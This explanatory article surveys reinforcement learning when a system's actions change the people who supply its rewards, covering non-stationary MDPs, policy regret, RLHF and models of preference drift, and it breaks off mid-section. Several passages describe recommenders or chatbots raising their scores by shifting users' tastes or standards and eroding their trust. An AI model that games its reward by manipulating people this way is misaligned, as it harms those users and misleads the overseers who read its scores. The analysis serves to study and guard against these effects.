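# Reinforcement learning when the policy changes the person giving the feedback

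## Reinforcement learning and its assumption of a fixed environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores over time. Its prominent early applications were games and robots, where the rules stay the same throughout training. Much reinforcement learning now relies on feedback from people. Recommender systems learn from which songs and videos their users click and finish, and chatbots learn from human judgements of their answers. After thousands of these recommendations or answers, a person's tastes, beliefs or standards may change, and the scores then change too. This is a problem because most guarantees of the standard theory assume that the environment's rules are fixed.

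### The learning loop

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) formulates a music service that plays one track after another as a reinforcement learning problem. At each step, the system uses the *state*, here the listener's history so far, to choose an *action*, which is the next track from the catalogue. It turns the listener's response into a *reward*, which is 1 for a like, plus one tenth of the fraction of the track that the listener heard. A track that the listener likes and hears to the end gives a reward of 1.1, and one that the listener skips halfway through without liking it gives 0.05. The system then adds the track and the response to the history, which becomes the next state. Tracks that listeners look up themselves also enter the history, but they do not count as actions because the system did not choose them.

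A chatbot fits the same description. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the reward is a score for how good the reply was. (Where that score comes from takes some explaining, and follows below.)

The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose actions. For every state, it gives each available action a probability. After a run of likes, for example, it might give a familiar artist a probability of 0.8 and an unfamiliar one 0.2. Learning means changing these probabilities.

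It would be short-sighted to change them only with an eye to the next reward, because a choice made now affects what happens later. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Matveev and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a like on the next track counts for 0.9 and a like ten tracks ahead for about 0.35. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards the system adds up when it chooses. Discounting makes the cut-off gradual, and theorists use 1/(1 − γ) as a rough measure of the horizon, which here is ten tracks.

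The horizon can determine which song a system plays. Suppose a familiar hit earns a reward of 1.1 now but leaves the listener a little bored, so that the next two tracks earn 0.1 each. An unfamiliar song earns only 0.1 now but gets the listener interested, so that the next two tracks earn 1.1 each. A system with a horizon of one step plays the hit. Over three steps with γ = 0.9, the hit is worth 1.27 and the unfamiliar song 1.98, so a system with this longer horizon plays the unfamiliar song because of its effect on the listener. The sum does not distinguish welcome effects on the listener from unwelcome ones.

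### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ comes next if the system takes action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a), the immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
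- the discount factor γ.

The word "Markov" refers to a restriction in the third part. The next state may depend on the present state and action, but not on how the system reached that state, so the state must already include anything about the past that matters for the future. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that writing down some states and actions does not make the model correct. If the state leaves out information needed to predict what comes next, the system is solving a different problem from the one its designers intended.

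A system's information about a person is nearly always incomplete. A music service records skips and likes, but it cannot directly observe taste, mood or boredom. Such cases can be modelled as a *partially observed* MDP, or POMDP. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an environment that runs on an ordinary MDP whose underlying state the system cannot use when it chooses an action. The system receives observations that give clues to the state, and it must choose based on all its past observations and actions, or on a running estimate of the hidden state that it computes from them. YouTube's recommender worked roughly this way when Chen, Beutel and colleagues described it in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018). A neural network condensed each user's past interactions into a list of numbers that served as the system's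 estimate of the user's current interests.

The easy alternative is to treat the observations as if they were the state. According to the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard method called Q-learning handles small mismatches between the two well, but it is no longer guaranteed to settle on an answer, and researchers have built simple environments in which it swings back and forth.

### What "stationary" means, and what depends on it

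An MDP is *stationary* if its transition probabilities and reward function do not change over time. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls stationarity "the key assumption in defining MDPs".

The assumption allows the environment's state to change, as long as the rule by which it changes stays the same. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat that learns when to switch on the heater. The room's temperature goes up and down all day, largely because of what the thermostat does, but the thermostat has no control over how fast the room warms with the heater on or cools with it off.

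Whether a change in a person breaks the assumption depends on what the designers include in the state. Suppose a listener tires of a song after the fifth play. If the state includes the number of plays, the tiring is part of the fixed law and the MDP remains stationary. If it doesn't, the same song in the same recorded state earns a reward of 1.1 in March and 0.05 in May, so the rules appear to have changed. In principle, designers could always add enough information to the state to make the law fixed again. A thermometer reading is enough for a room, but a person would require a record of everything that shapes taste and judgement, and a law of how they develop, neither of which anyone has.

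Several standard results lean on stationarity, and the most basic concerns the estimates of long-run value. Write Q(s, a) for the return to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best Q available in the next state)

When P and r are known, one can solve the equation by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Chen and colleagues show that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, forty-four passes reduce it to less than one per cent of its original size. When P and r are unknown, Q-learning reaches the same values from experience, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. The argument works because every pass moves the estimates towards the same target. If the target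 shifts by up to d before each pass, the same inequality shows only that the error will settle at or below γd/(1 − γ), which is nine times d for γ = 0.9. A longer horizon makes this worse because the multiplier grows as γ approaches 1.

Stationarity also gives meaning to the phrase "the best policy". In a stationary MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy achieves the highest possible value from every starting state, and it need not depend on time. If the rules change over time, the best policy for March may be a poor one for June. If the rules change in response to the policy, each candidate policy faces the different environment it has produced, and it is no longer obvious which environment to use when comparing policies.

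Companies can rarely risk trying out a half-trained policy on customers, so they train new policies on logs that earlier policies produced. They usually reweight the logs to correct for the difference between the policies. If the old policy played a certain track one time in ten in a given state, and the new policy would play it five times in ten, each logged play of that track in that state counts five times. This requires *overlap*, meaning the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, because reweighting can't supply responses that were never recorded. It also requires listeners to respond today as they did when the log was made, because the weights correct only for how often the system chose each track, not for changes in how listeners respond.

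Even in a stationary environment, a full correction has to account for different policies leading users into different states. The exact weights for this vary so much that Chen and colleagues at YouTube kept only the ratio for the current action and ignored the difference between the user states that the old and new policies produce. They accepted a slight bias in return for steadier estimates. This is a sensible engineering trade, but the difference they ignored is the policy's effect on the user.

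### Rewards from clicks and watch time

Commercial recommenders usually infer what people want from their behaviour, which is plentiful and free, rather than asking them. In the YouTube system of Chen and colleagues, a video that the user did not click received zero reward, and the system summed rewards over a horizon of four to ten hours. New events entered training within a day. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose two main feeds had 400 million daily users according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), builds its reward from playing time. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a method that compares how long a viewer watched a video with how long the same viewer watched earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter by that measure get +1, anything the viewer marked with "dislike" gets −1, and the rest are left out. Part of the training data consists of responses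 to the system's own recommendations. The engineers hold that such signals "directly reflect real user preferences". That may be true at the moment of watching, but the method judges each viewing against the viewer's own past viewing, and on a feed like this one much of that came from earlier recommendations.

### Rewards from human ratings

Language models get their reward indirectly, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Engineers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, and use these to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score any reply. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores one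 point higher, it is about 73 per cent. Finally, the engineers train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying far from the model they started with.

Lambert points out that much of the usual framework does not apply here. The prompt comes from a dataset, the reply is the single action, and the episode ends. The reply does not affect the next prompt, and there are no later rewards to discount, although one can model a conversation of several turns with a longer horizon. The raters are absent while the policy trains, and the reward model is fixed to the judgements they made earlier, so the policy cannot change its raters within one round. But leading models go through many rounds of training, and where fresh ratings come from people who have been using the previous version, those people have had time to change.

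### What data can and cannot settle

Suppose a music service plays a listener more and more ambient music over six months, and its log shows that the listener likes more and more of it. The service may have discovered a taste the listener always had, or it may have created that taste. More data of the same kind may not help us tell which happened.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. For example, if the data only ever show the sum of two numbers, and the sum is 10, no amount of data will reveal whether the numbers are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) asks whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would have produced the same observations. More data of the same kind averages out noise, but it can't determine a quantity that is not identifiable.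 That requires either a different kind of data, such as data from a period when the service chose some tracks at random, or an assumption from outside the data.

### When the environment is a person

Textbooks do acknowledge that the rules may change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists user behaviour, network traffic and the weather among the things that can change after a system is deployed, and recommends continual learning and adaptive policies. This is good advice for the weather, which changes regardless of what the system does. Such change is called passive non-stationarity, and a system that keeps learning can follow it. A listener's taste may also change because of what the service has played. This is active non-stationarity, and a system that keeps adapting to it is adapting partly to its own effects.

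The listener also differs from the weather in being the source of the reward. A thermostat can change the temperature, but not which temperature counts as right. A recommender or chatbot may be able to change what counts as right, because its actions affect the person who decides what earns a reward. It can then raise its return by serving people's existing tastes and standards or by shifting them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. An ordinary MDP has one fixed reward function, so it cannot represent the difference between how a person would have judged the system before they changed and how they judge it afterwards. Some researchers have therefore moved to dynamic-reward MDPs, where actions can change the reward function.

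## How a person's reactions break the assumption

Learning algorithms can cope with an environment that changes independently of their actions. When their actions cause the change, the same algorithms can settle on a bad policy and still score perfectly on the usual measure of success.

### Passive, active and hybrid change

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies changing environments by what drives the change. Besides passive and active non-stationarity, its scheme includes a *hybrid* kind, in which both outside factors and the system's past actions change the environment. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) builds on this scheme.

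Their simulations include an example of each. In a diabetes simulator, the patient's insulin sensitivity switches between two settings whatever treatment the system chooses, so the change is passive. A simulated car loses engine power in proportion to how fast the system has been driving it, so the change is active. A fleet of air ambulances is the hybrid case, because the rate of urgent calls rises and falls by itself while each ambulance gets slower the more the dispatcher uses it. A music listener is also a hybrid case. Over six months, the listener gets older, makes new friends and hears a lot of ambient music.

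Chandak and colleagues draw the difference as a graph. Picture a row of boxes M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where each box is a complete decision problem with its own transition probabilities and rewards. M₁ might be the listener in the first week, and M₂ the same listener in the second. Under each box is a record, H₁, H₂, H₃, of what the system did that week and how the listener responded. An arrow leads from each box to the next, because next week's listener develops out of this week's. If the change is passive, those are the only arrows into the later boxes. If it is active, an arrow also leads from H₁ to M₂, from H₂ to M₃, and so on down the row. In symbols, the chance of each possible next problem is

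Pr(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ, Hᵢ),

and under passive change, leaving out Hᵢ makes no difference.

The same division appears in work on prediction from data streams. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) uses the terms performative drift and intrinsic drift, and notes that one system can have both. Khetarpal and colleagues thought the hybrid case best represented many real applications, but found that a clear majority of experiments assumed passive change. Six years later, Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* that much of the literature in their field treats change as external.

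### New users and changed users

The responses in a service's log can change because different people are using the service, or because the same people respond differently. Statisticians call a change in who the users are *covariate shift*, and a change in how a given user responds *concept shift*. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give examples of both from news recommendation. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, which is covariate shift. Reading a fake story can make it seem more accurate, and so presumably make similar stories more interesting to the same reader, which is concept shift. (Their title refers to shifts of either kind that an algorithm itself causes.)

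A change in people's tastes and a change in which people remain can have the same effect on an average. Suppose a news site has 500 partisan readers who click on 60 per cent of its inflammatory stories and 500 moderate readers who click on 20 per cent. The average click rate is 40 per cent. If 200 moderates leave, the average rises to 45 per cent, although nobody's taste has changed. The average also rises to 45 per cent if everyone stays and the moderates' click rate increases to 30 per cent.

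Following individual readers over time would distinguish these two cases, but it would not show what caused either shift, because both kinds can be passive or active. For example, an ageing population changes who arrives at a hospital regardless of its software. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a system that predicts how urgently patients need care may also change who arrives, while the relationship between symptoms and illness stays the same.

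Covariate shift is usually easier for a learning system to handle than concept shift. If the state identifies the kind of reader well enough, the best action for each kind stays the same and only the mix of readers changes. Under concept shift, the same action towards the same reader earns a different reward, so what the system has learned about that reader goes out of date.

### How algorithms follow passive drift

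Under passive drift, a learner needs a rule for how much past data to use. The simplest setting is the *bandit* problem, an MDP with only one state, where the system repeatedly picks from a set of options with unknown average rewards. A standard algorithm estimates each option's average from all the data so far, adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried, and picks the option with the highest total. If rewards drift, old data make these estimates inaccurate. A *sliding window* addresses this by using only the last w observations. A longer window averages out more noise but includes more stale data.

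The right window length depends on how much the reward function is expected to change. Theorists cap its total change over T rounds at a *variation budget*, B. For a problem with one unknown parameter, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) sets the window to about (T/B)^(2/3). Over a million rounds, a budget of 1 gives a window of 10,000 observations, and a budget of 8 gives 2,500.

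In a full MDP, the transition probabilities can also drift. In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) set separate budgets for changes in rewards and transitions, each the sum over time of the largest change for any state and action at each step. They found that relying only on a window of recent observations can fail, because mixing observations from different times can produce an estimated model in which some states seem very hard to reach. Their algorithm therefore considers a wider range of models than the data strictly support.

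*Restarts* are a cruder way to forget. The algorithm in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) runs Q-learning for a fixed period, discards everything it has learned, and starts again. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by keeping part of the old estimates and restarting only when recent rewards suggest that relearning would help. These changes reduced the losses from drift by 74 and 91 per cent in two artificial environments.

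The usual measure of those losses is *dynamic regret*. For each round, take the reward that the best policy for that round would have earned, subtract what the learner earned, and add up the differences:

dynamic regret = Σₜ (best expected reward available in round t − reward received in round t)

The best algorithms keep this to about B^(1/3) × T^(2/3), ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. With a budget of 1 and a million rounds, that is 10,000, or a hundredth of a point per round. Mao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) achieves optimal rates in most settings without knowing the budget. It schedules copies of an ordinary algorithm over stretches of different lengths, so that short copies detect large changes quickly and long ones eventually detect small changes.

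According to *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013), if the budget grows in proportion to T, the regret must too, because the environment changes as fast as any learner can learn about it. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that even a learner with almost noise-free data has to keep checking options it has rejected, in case they have improved. When the feedback comes from a person, these checks may themselves change what the person likes. For example, playing jazz every week to see whether a listener has come to like it can cause the listener to like it.

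*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves a sharper result for preferences that stay constant between sudden switches. The assistant keeps a memory of what its user likes. The user's preferences switch at most K times in T rounds, and the assistant makes an error in each round in which it fails to choose what the user now likes best. If the user corrects it after a mistake, for example by saying that they now prefer Sprite to Coke, the assistant updates its memory and makes at most one error per switch. The total is therefore O(K), meaning that it grows no faster than the number of switches. Without feedback after its actions, the assistant cannot tell when a switch has happened, and its errors grow in proportion to T. With three switches in 1,000 rounds, the assistant makes at most three errors if it gets this feedback, and errs in some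 fixed fraction of the 1,000 rounds if it doesn't.

The proof takes the switches as given. If the assistant's own behaviour caused one every ten rounds, K would be T/10 and the errors would grow in proportion to T. Errors are also counted against what the user wants at the time, so an assistant that served Coke until the user wanted nothing else would make no further errors by serving it.

### A robot that wears out its motors

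All these guarantees for drift require the change to be external. Cheung and colleagues require rewards and transitions to vary independently of the policy. Wei and Luo assume that all T reward functions are fixed before the learner makes its first choice. Chandak and colleagues use a toy robot to show what can happen when the policy causes the change.

The robot does one task a day, by either walking or running. Walking earns 8. Running finishes the task sooner and earns 10, but it wears down the motors. Suppose each day of running cuts all later returns, from walking as well as running, by 5 per cent.

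| Day | Running every day: reward that day | Running every day: total so far | Walking every day: reward that day | Walking every day: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 53 | 8 | 48 |
| 11 | 6.0 | 86 | 8 | 88 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 157 | 8 | 240 |

Over 30 days, running earns about 157 and walking earns 240, yet a method that treats the wear as external chooses running every day. If the motors are at a fraction c of their original condition, running earns 10c today and walking earns 8c, so running earns 25% more for any c. A sliding window gives the algorithm fresher estimates of 10c and 8c, and a restart makes it relearn them from nothing while the motors stay worn. Neither changes the comparison.

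Forecasting the decline doesn't help if the forecast ignores its cause. Chandak and colleagues point out that the returns from walking also fall in data from a robot that mostly runs. An algorithm that extends this trend will predict that walking gets worse every day, even for a robot that only walks. Their estimator, OPEN, corrects for which policy was wearing out the motors when the data was collected.

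Dynamic regret doesn't detect the mistake. The robot that runs every day always takes the best action for that day's motors, so its dynamic regret is zero. The robot that walks could have earned 2 more on each of the 30 days, so its dynamic regret is 60. By this measure, the robot that earns 240 has done worse than the one that earns 157. The variation budget doesn't detect the mistake either. Running every day changes the reward function by a total of only about 7.7, and walking every day doesn't change it at all, so the amount of change depends on the policy.

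The same arithmetic applies to a reader's trust in a news app as to the robot's motors. At first, the reader opens 8 of every 100 sober headlines and 10 of every 100 sensational ones. But the sensational stories disappoint, and each day of them makes the reader 5 per cent less likely to open anything from the app, including sober headlines. On any day when the app shows both kinds, the reader is still 25 per cent more likely to open a sensational headline than a sober one. The app's engineers will see clicks fall month after month and may put this down to the season or a competitor. Even a proper experiment that showed one group only sober headlines and another only sensational ones would find more total clicks in the sensational group if it stopped within ten days.

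### A measure that counts reactions

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that ordinary regret is a flawed measure when the environment reacts to the learner. It compares the learner's actions with alternatives while holding fixed everything the learner did earlier. The comparison therefore describes an impossible situation, such as an app that showed sober headlines to a reader whose trust reflects a month of sensational ones. A learner that is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", as Arora and colleagues put it, can achieve low regret of this kind by making the alternatives perform worse.

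They proposed *policy regret* instead. It compares the learner's total with what the learner would have earned by following another course of action from the start, given the reactions that course would have produced. On this measure, the running robot has a regret of at least 83 (240 minus 157), and the walking robot does better.

Policy regret is the better measure, but it makes learning harder because nobody observes the reactions to actions the system did not take. Arora and colleagues show that learning is still possible if the environment's memory is short, meaning that its reactions depend only on the last m actions. The learner picks an action, repeats it for a batch of more than m rounds, and judges it by the average reward over the batch. If a reader's memory lasted seven days and an app kept each style of headline for four weeks, the previous style would affect only the first week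 of data in each batch. For the ordinary bandit problem, policy regret over T rounds then grows as T^(2/3), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Would a larger state solve the problem?

One could object that the robot example leaves the condition of the motors, c, out of the state. If the state includes c, the rules stay fixed. Running always reduces c to 0.95c and earns 10c, while walking leaves c unchanged and earns 8c. An ordinary algorithm with a long enough horizon can then learn that running lowers later rewards. By the same reasoning, the news app's environment would be stationary again if the state included the reader's trust.

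This is formally right. Khetarpal and colleagues show that any MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities change over time is equivalent to a stationary POMDP in which time is one of the hidden variables. If the system's actions drive the change, the hidden part of the state can be a context that changes with those actions according to a fixed rule. But Khetarpal and colleagues warn that the general version remains "unwieldy" because the right action may depend on the entire history.

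The first practical difficulty is that the missing part of the state is hidden. An engineer can inspect a motor, but the news app has only clicks, and sometimes the observations contain no warning. Chandak and colleagues describe an industrial motor that degrades without any effect on performance until it breaks. Similarly, a reader may open stories at the usual rate until the day they delete the app.

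A person also can't be reset. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate how an environment works by running it repeatedly from the same starting point. The engineer can fit the robot with new motors to compare a month of walking with a month of running. A reader who has had a month of sensational headlines can't go back and have a month of sober ones instead. The app can try the two on different readers, but it then has to assume that those readers would have reacted alike to the same headlines.

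Other methods learn from one long history without resets, as long as every state can occur again. Cheung and colleagues explicitly assume that, from any state, some policy can reach any other state within a finite expected time. This assumption fails if the state includes the date, because no date recurs. It is also doubtful for much of what matters in people. For example, a reader who has caught a newspaper lying may never trust it in the same way again.

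Arora and colleagues prove that a learner may be unable to recover from a single irreversible mistake. In their example, one particular first move leads to the worst possible outcome in every later round, and any other first move leads to the best. The learner cannot know which move to avoid. For any algorithm, there is an environment of this kind in which the algorithm's expected policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, however much it learns later. A stationary MDP with two states, ruined and not ruined, describes the situation correctly, but that description doesn't help a learner already in the ruined state.

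The objection is strongest where influence fades. Hwang and colleagues represent a user's hidden preferences as a list of numbers xₜ, and the recommended item as another list uₜ. Each recommendation shifts the preferences, and the reward depends on how well the item matches them:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise  
reward = uₜᵀ C xₜ + noise

The matrix A describes how much of the current preferences carries over, B how an item changes them, and C how preferences and items combine into a reward. The learner knows none of these matrices and never sees xₜ. Hwang and colleagues assume that the effect of each recommendation shrinks geometrically. If 80 per cent of it remained after each day, less than 1 per cent would be left after 21 days. Their algorithm therefore plans in blocks. It lets earlier influence fade during the first part of each block and learns from the rest. Its regret, measured against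 the best sequence of recommendations, including that sequence's effects on the user, grows only as √T. Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 1,000, compared with a guarantee on the order of 10,000 for the previous method.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) reaches the same √T rate for a more general opponent that reacts to the learner's policies, in an environment with a hidden state. The opponent's memory must be bounded or fade geometrically, similar policies must provoke similar reactions, and a short run of observations must reveal differences in how the hidden state behaves. For a recommender, these conditions are assumptions about human psychology. They may be reasonable for boredom with a song, which tends to pass, but are much less plausible for a political conversion. They also exclude the robot, because its motors never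 recover.

Chandak and colleagues avoid modelling the hidden state. They assume that a policy's performance changes according to a fixed rule, so its past performance is enough to predict how it will change next. This requires less than knowing the person's state of mind, but they acknowledge that the assumption fails in cases such as a motor breaking without warning.

Even a complete state would not guarantee that the app treats its readers well. Suppose the app can measure trust exactly, knows how headlines affect it, and maximises total clicks over 30 days. Its best plan is to show sober headlines for 25 days and sensational ones for the last five. In the robot's units, this plan yields about 245, slightly more than the 240 from showing sober headlines throughout, because the 30-day total does not include the value of any trust left on day 31.

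## Models of how a person's feedback changes in response to the policy

A system needs an equation that predicts a person's reactions in order to plan around them. Researchers have proposed several, based on different psychological effects. They disagree about what changes (the person's ratings, tastes, boredom or willingness to stay) and about whether repetition makes people like something more or less.

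### Praise that fades as a skill improves

A trainer gives a puppy a treat the first time it sits on command. Once the puppy sits every time, the trainer stops giving this feedback, even though they still want it to sit.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people treat software this way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. For the first two rounds, each group saw the dog either walk straight through the forbidden cells, take a safe detour, or take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Workers scored each step from −50 to 50. They gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8 if their dog had previously crossed the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had already taken the detour twice, and −10.8 if it had taken the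 best route. Fatigue could explain why earlier studies found that trainers' praise tapers off, but it doesn't explain why, after the same number of rounds, one group praised a step that another scolded.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of those values, weighted by how often the learner currently picks each action. Suppose a good action has a value of 10, a mediocre one 4 and a bad one 0, and the learner almost always picks either the good or the bad one.

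| How often the learner picks the good action | V | Feedback for good | Feedback for mediocre | Feedback for bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | +9 | +3 | −1 |
| 50% | 5 | +5 | −1 | −5 |
| 90% | 9 | +1 | −5 | −9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −6 | −10 |

The trainer gradually stops praising the good action as the learner masters it. The trainer praises the mediocre action if they are used to seeing worse, but scolds the learner for it if they are used to seeing better, as happened with the detour.

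This is a problem for a learner that treats feedback as a fixed measure of quality. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, predicts the trainer's feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls this a policy-independent model, because it assumes that feedback does not depend on what the learner currently does. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how TAMER can fail on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and they also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward, because the single reward was weaker than the earlier burst and lowered TAMER's estimate for staying below its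 estimate for moving.

Advise, a method that Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, treats each piece of feedback as a label marking an action right or wrong. The method assumes that each label is correct with some probability C, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains. If C is 0.8 and both answers are equally likely at the start, three approvals raise the probability that the action is right to 98 per cent. This handles careless mistakes well, but it doesn't account for a trainer whose standards rise. If the trainer approves a mediocre action three times early on and disapproves of it three times later, the labels cancel and the probability returns to 50 per cent.

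COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method of MacGlashan and colleagues, uses the feedback f to adjust the policy directly:

change in policy parameters = α × f × (gradient of the action's probability) ÷ (the action's probability)

The learning rate α sets the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged, so a trainer can stop praising a mastered skill without erasing it. If the feedback equals the advantage, the method converges to a local optimum, because V is the same for every action in a state and subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of the update. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) extends the proof to a version that spreads each piece of feedback over several recent actions. On the robot, COACH learned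 five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of them. However, one of the authors did the training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would perform with untrained users.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of adaptive rewards, leaves open whether mistaking such relative signals for rewards also destabilises other learning methods. The same mistake can mislead people who interpret ratings. If users score a chatbot's answers relative to what they have come to expect, their scores for the same answer may fall because the chatbot has improved, not because their tastes have changed.

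### Tastes that move towards or away from what is shown

Tastes do change in the model of Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*. They represent a person's taste p and each item q as arrows of length one, whose coordinates might stand for genres. The person's rating of an item is the product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the taste becomes

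p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length one,

where η sets how easily the person changes. The rule encodes *biased assimilation*: people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern took it from research on political polarisation.

Suppose a listener's taste is (0.60, 0.80), where the first number is for ambient music and the second for jazz. The service plays an ambient track, (1, 0), and η is 0.5. The rating is 0.60, so the update adds 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 to the first number, which gives (0.90, 0.80). This vector has length 1.20, and dividing by its length gives (0.75, 0.66). The table continues the calculation and does the same for a second listener, who starts out disliking ambient music.

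| Ambient tracks played | First listener (ambient, jazz) | Second listener (ambient, jazz) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | (−0.60, 0.80) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.66) | (−0.75, 0.66) |
| 2 | (0.86, 0.51) | (−0.86, 0.51) |
| 3 | (0.93, 0.37) | (−0.93, 0.37) |
| 5 | (0.98, 0.17) | (−0.98, 0.17) |

Both listeners lose most of their taste for jazz, although the service never played any. This happens because the arrow's length is fixed at one, so as one taste strengthens, the others weaken. Small initial differences also grow quickly. Two listeners who start almost neutral, at 0.05 and −0.05, reach 0.94 and −0.94 after ten plays.

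Maximising ratings is easy here, because the service can find any item the person likes even slightly and repeat it forever. The first listener preferred jazz, yet the amounts by which their ratings for ambient music fall short of a perfect 1 add up to only about 0.92, however many tracks the service plays. A system that finds out what people like therefore has little advantage over one that makes them like what it plays. Dean and Morgenstern also describe *mode collapse*, in which people with somewhat different tastes all converge on the same item, the nearest one available.

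They therefore propose trying to keep the person's taste close to where it started. The reward becomes p·p₀, the match between the present taste p and the initial taste p₀. Always recommending the item closest to p₀ fails, because the taste drifts to that item. Recommending several items at random can work, because their effects on the taste can cancel out.

For example, suppose the listener's taste lies midway between two styles, at an angle of 30 degrees to each. If the service picks one of the styles at random for each track, with equal probability, the taste stays near the middle on average. If the angles are 60 degrees, the styles are so far apart that a listener who leans towards one comes to dislike the other, and every track moves the taste further from the middle. In this symmetrical case, equal probabilities keep the taste near the middle only if the angles are below 45 degrees.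 In general, Dean and Morgenstern's method looks for probabilities that make p₀ the direction of strongest average pull, which requires a rich enough set of items. The taste settles only if people also become less changeable over time, because each new track keeps shifting it if η stays constant.

Keeping tastes fixed lowers ratings. With the two styles at 30 degrees, choosing between them by coin toss earns ratings of about 0.87 per track, while playing one style forever earns ratings that approach 1. A service rewarded for ratings would therefore let the taste drift.

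*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models amplification more generally, treating a user's interest as a dynamical system and analyzing when it runs to an extreme. It distinguishes echo chambers, in which repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest, from filter bubbles, in which the system shows the user a limited selection. According to *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020), the 2019 paper found that random exploration and a large pool of candidate items slow the movement toward an extreme.

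Some amplification models predict that a person's interest in a kind of content grows without limit. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object to these models because nobody's interest is unbounded. They also criticise a model in which the system's estimate of a person's taste directly changes that taste, because only the recommendations could change it.

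More recent models include forces that pull people back towards their initial opinions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) draws on the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion, in which people stay attached to their initial views. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users notice their opinions drifting and consume fewer recommendations, which lets their opinions move back. Earlier models assumed passive users who take in everything the system shows them.

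### Boredom and recovery

A person can tire of a song without ceasing to like it. In the *rebounding bandits* of Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, each item has a fixed base reward b and a satiation level s that starts at zero:

reward = b − λs  
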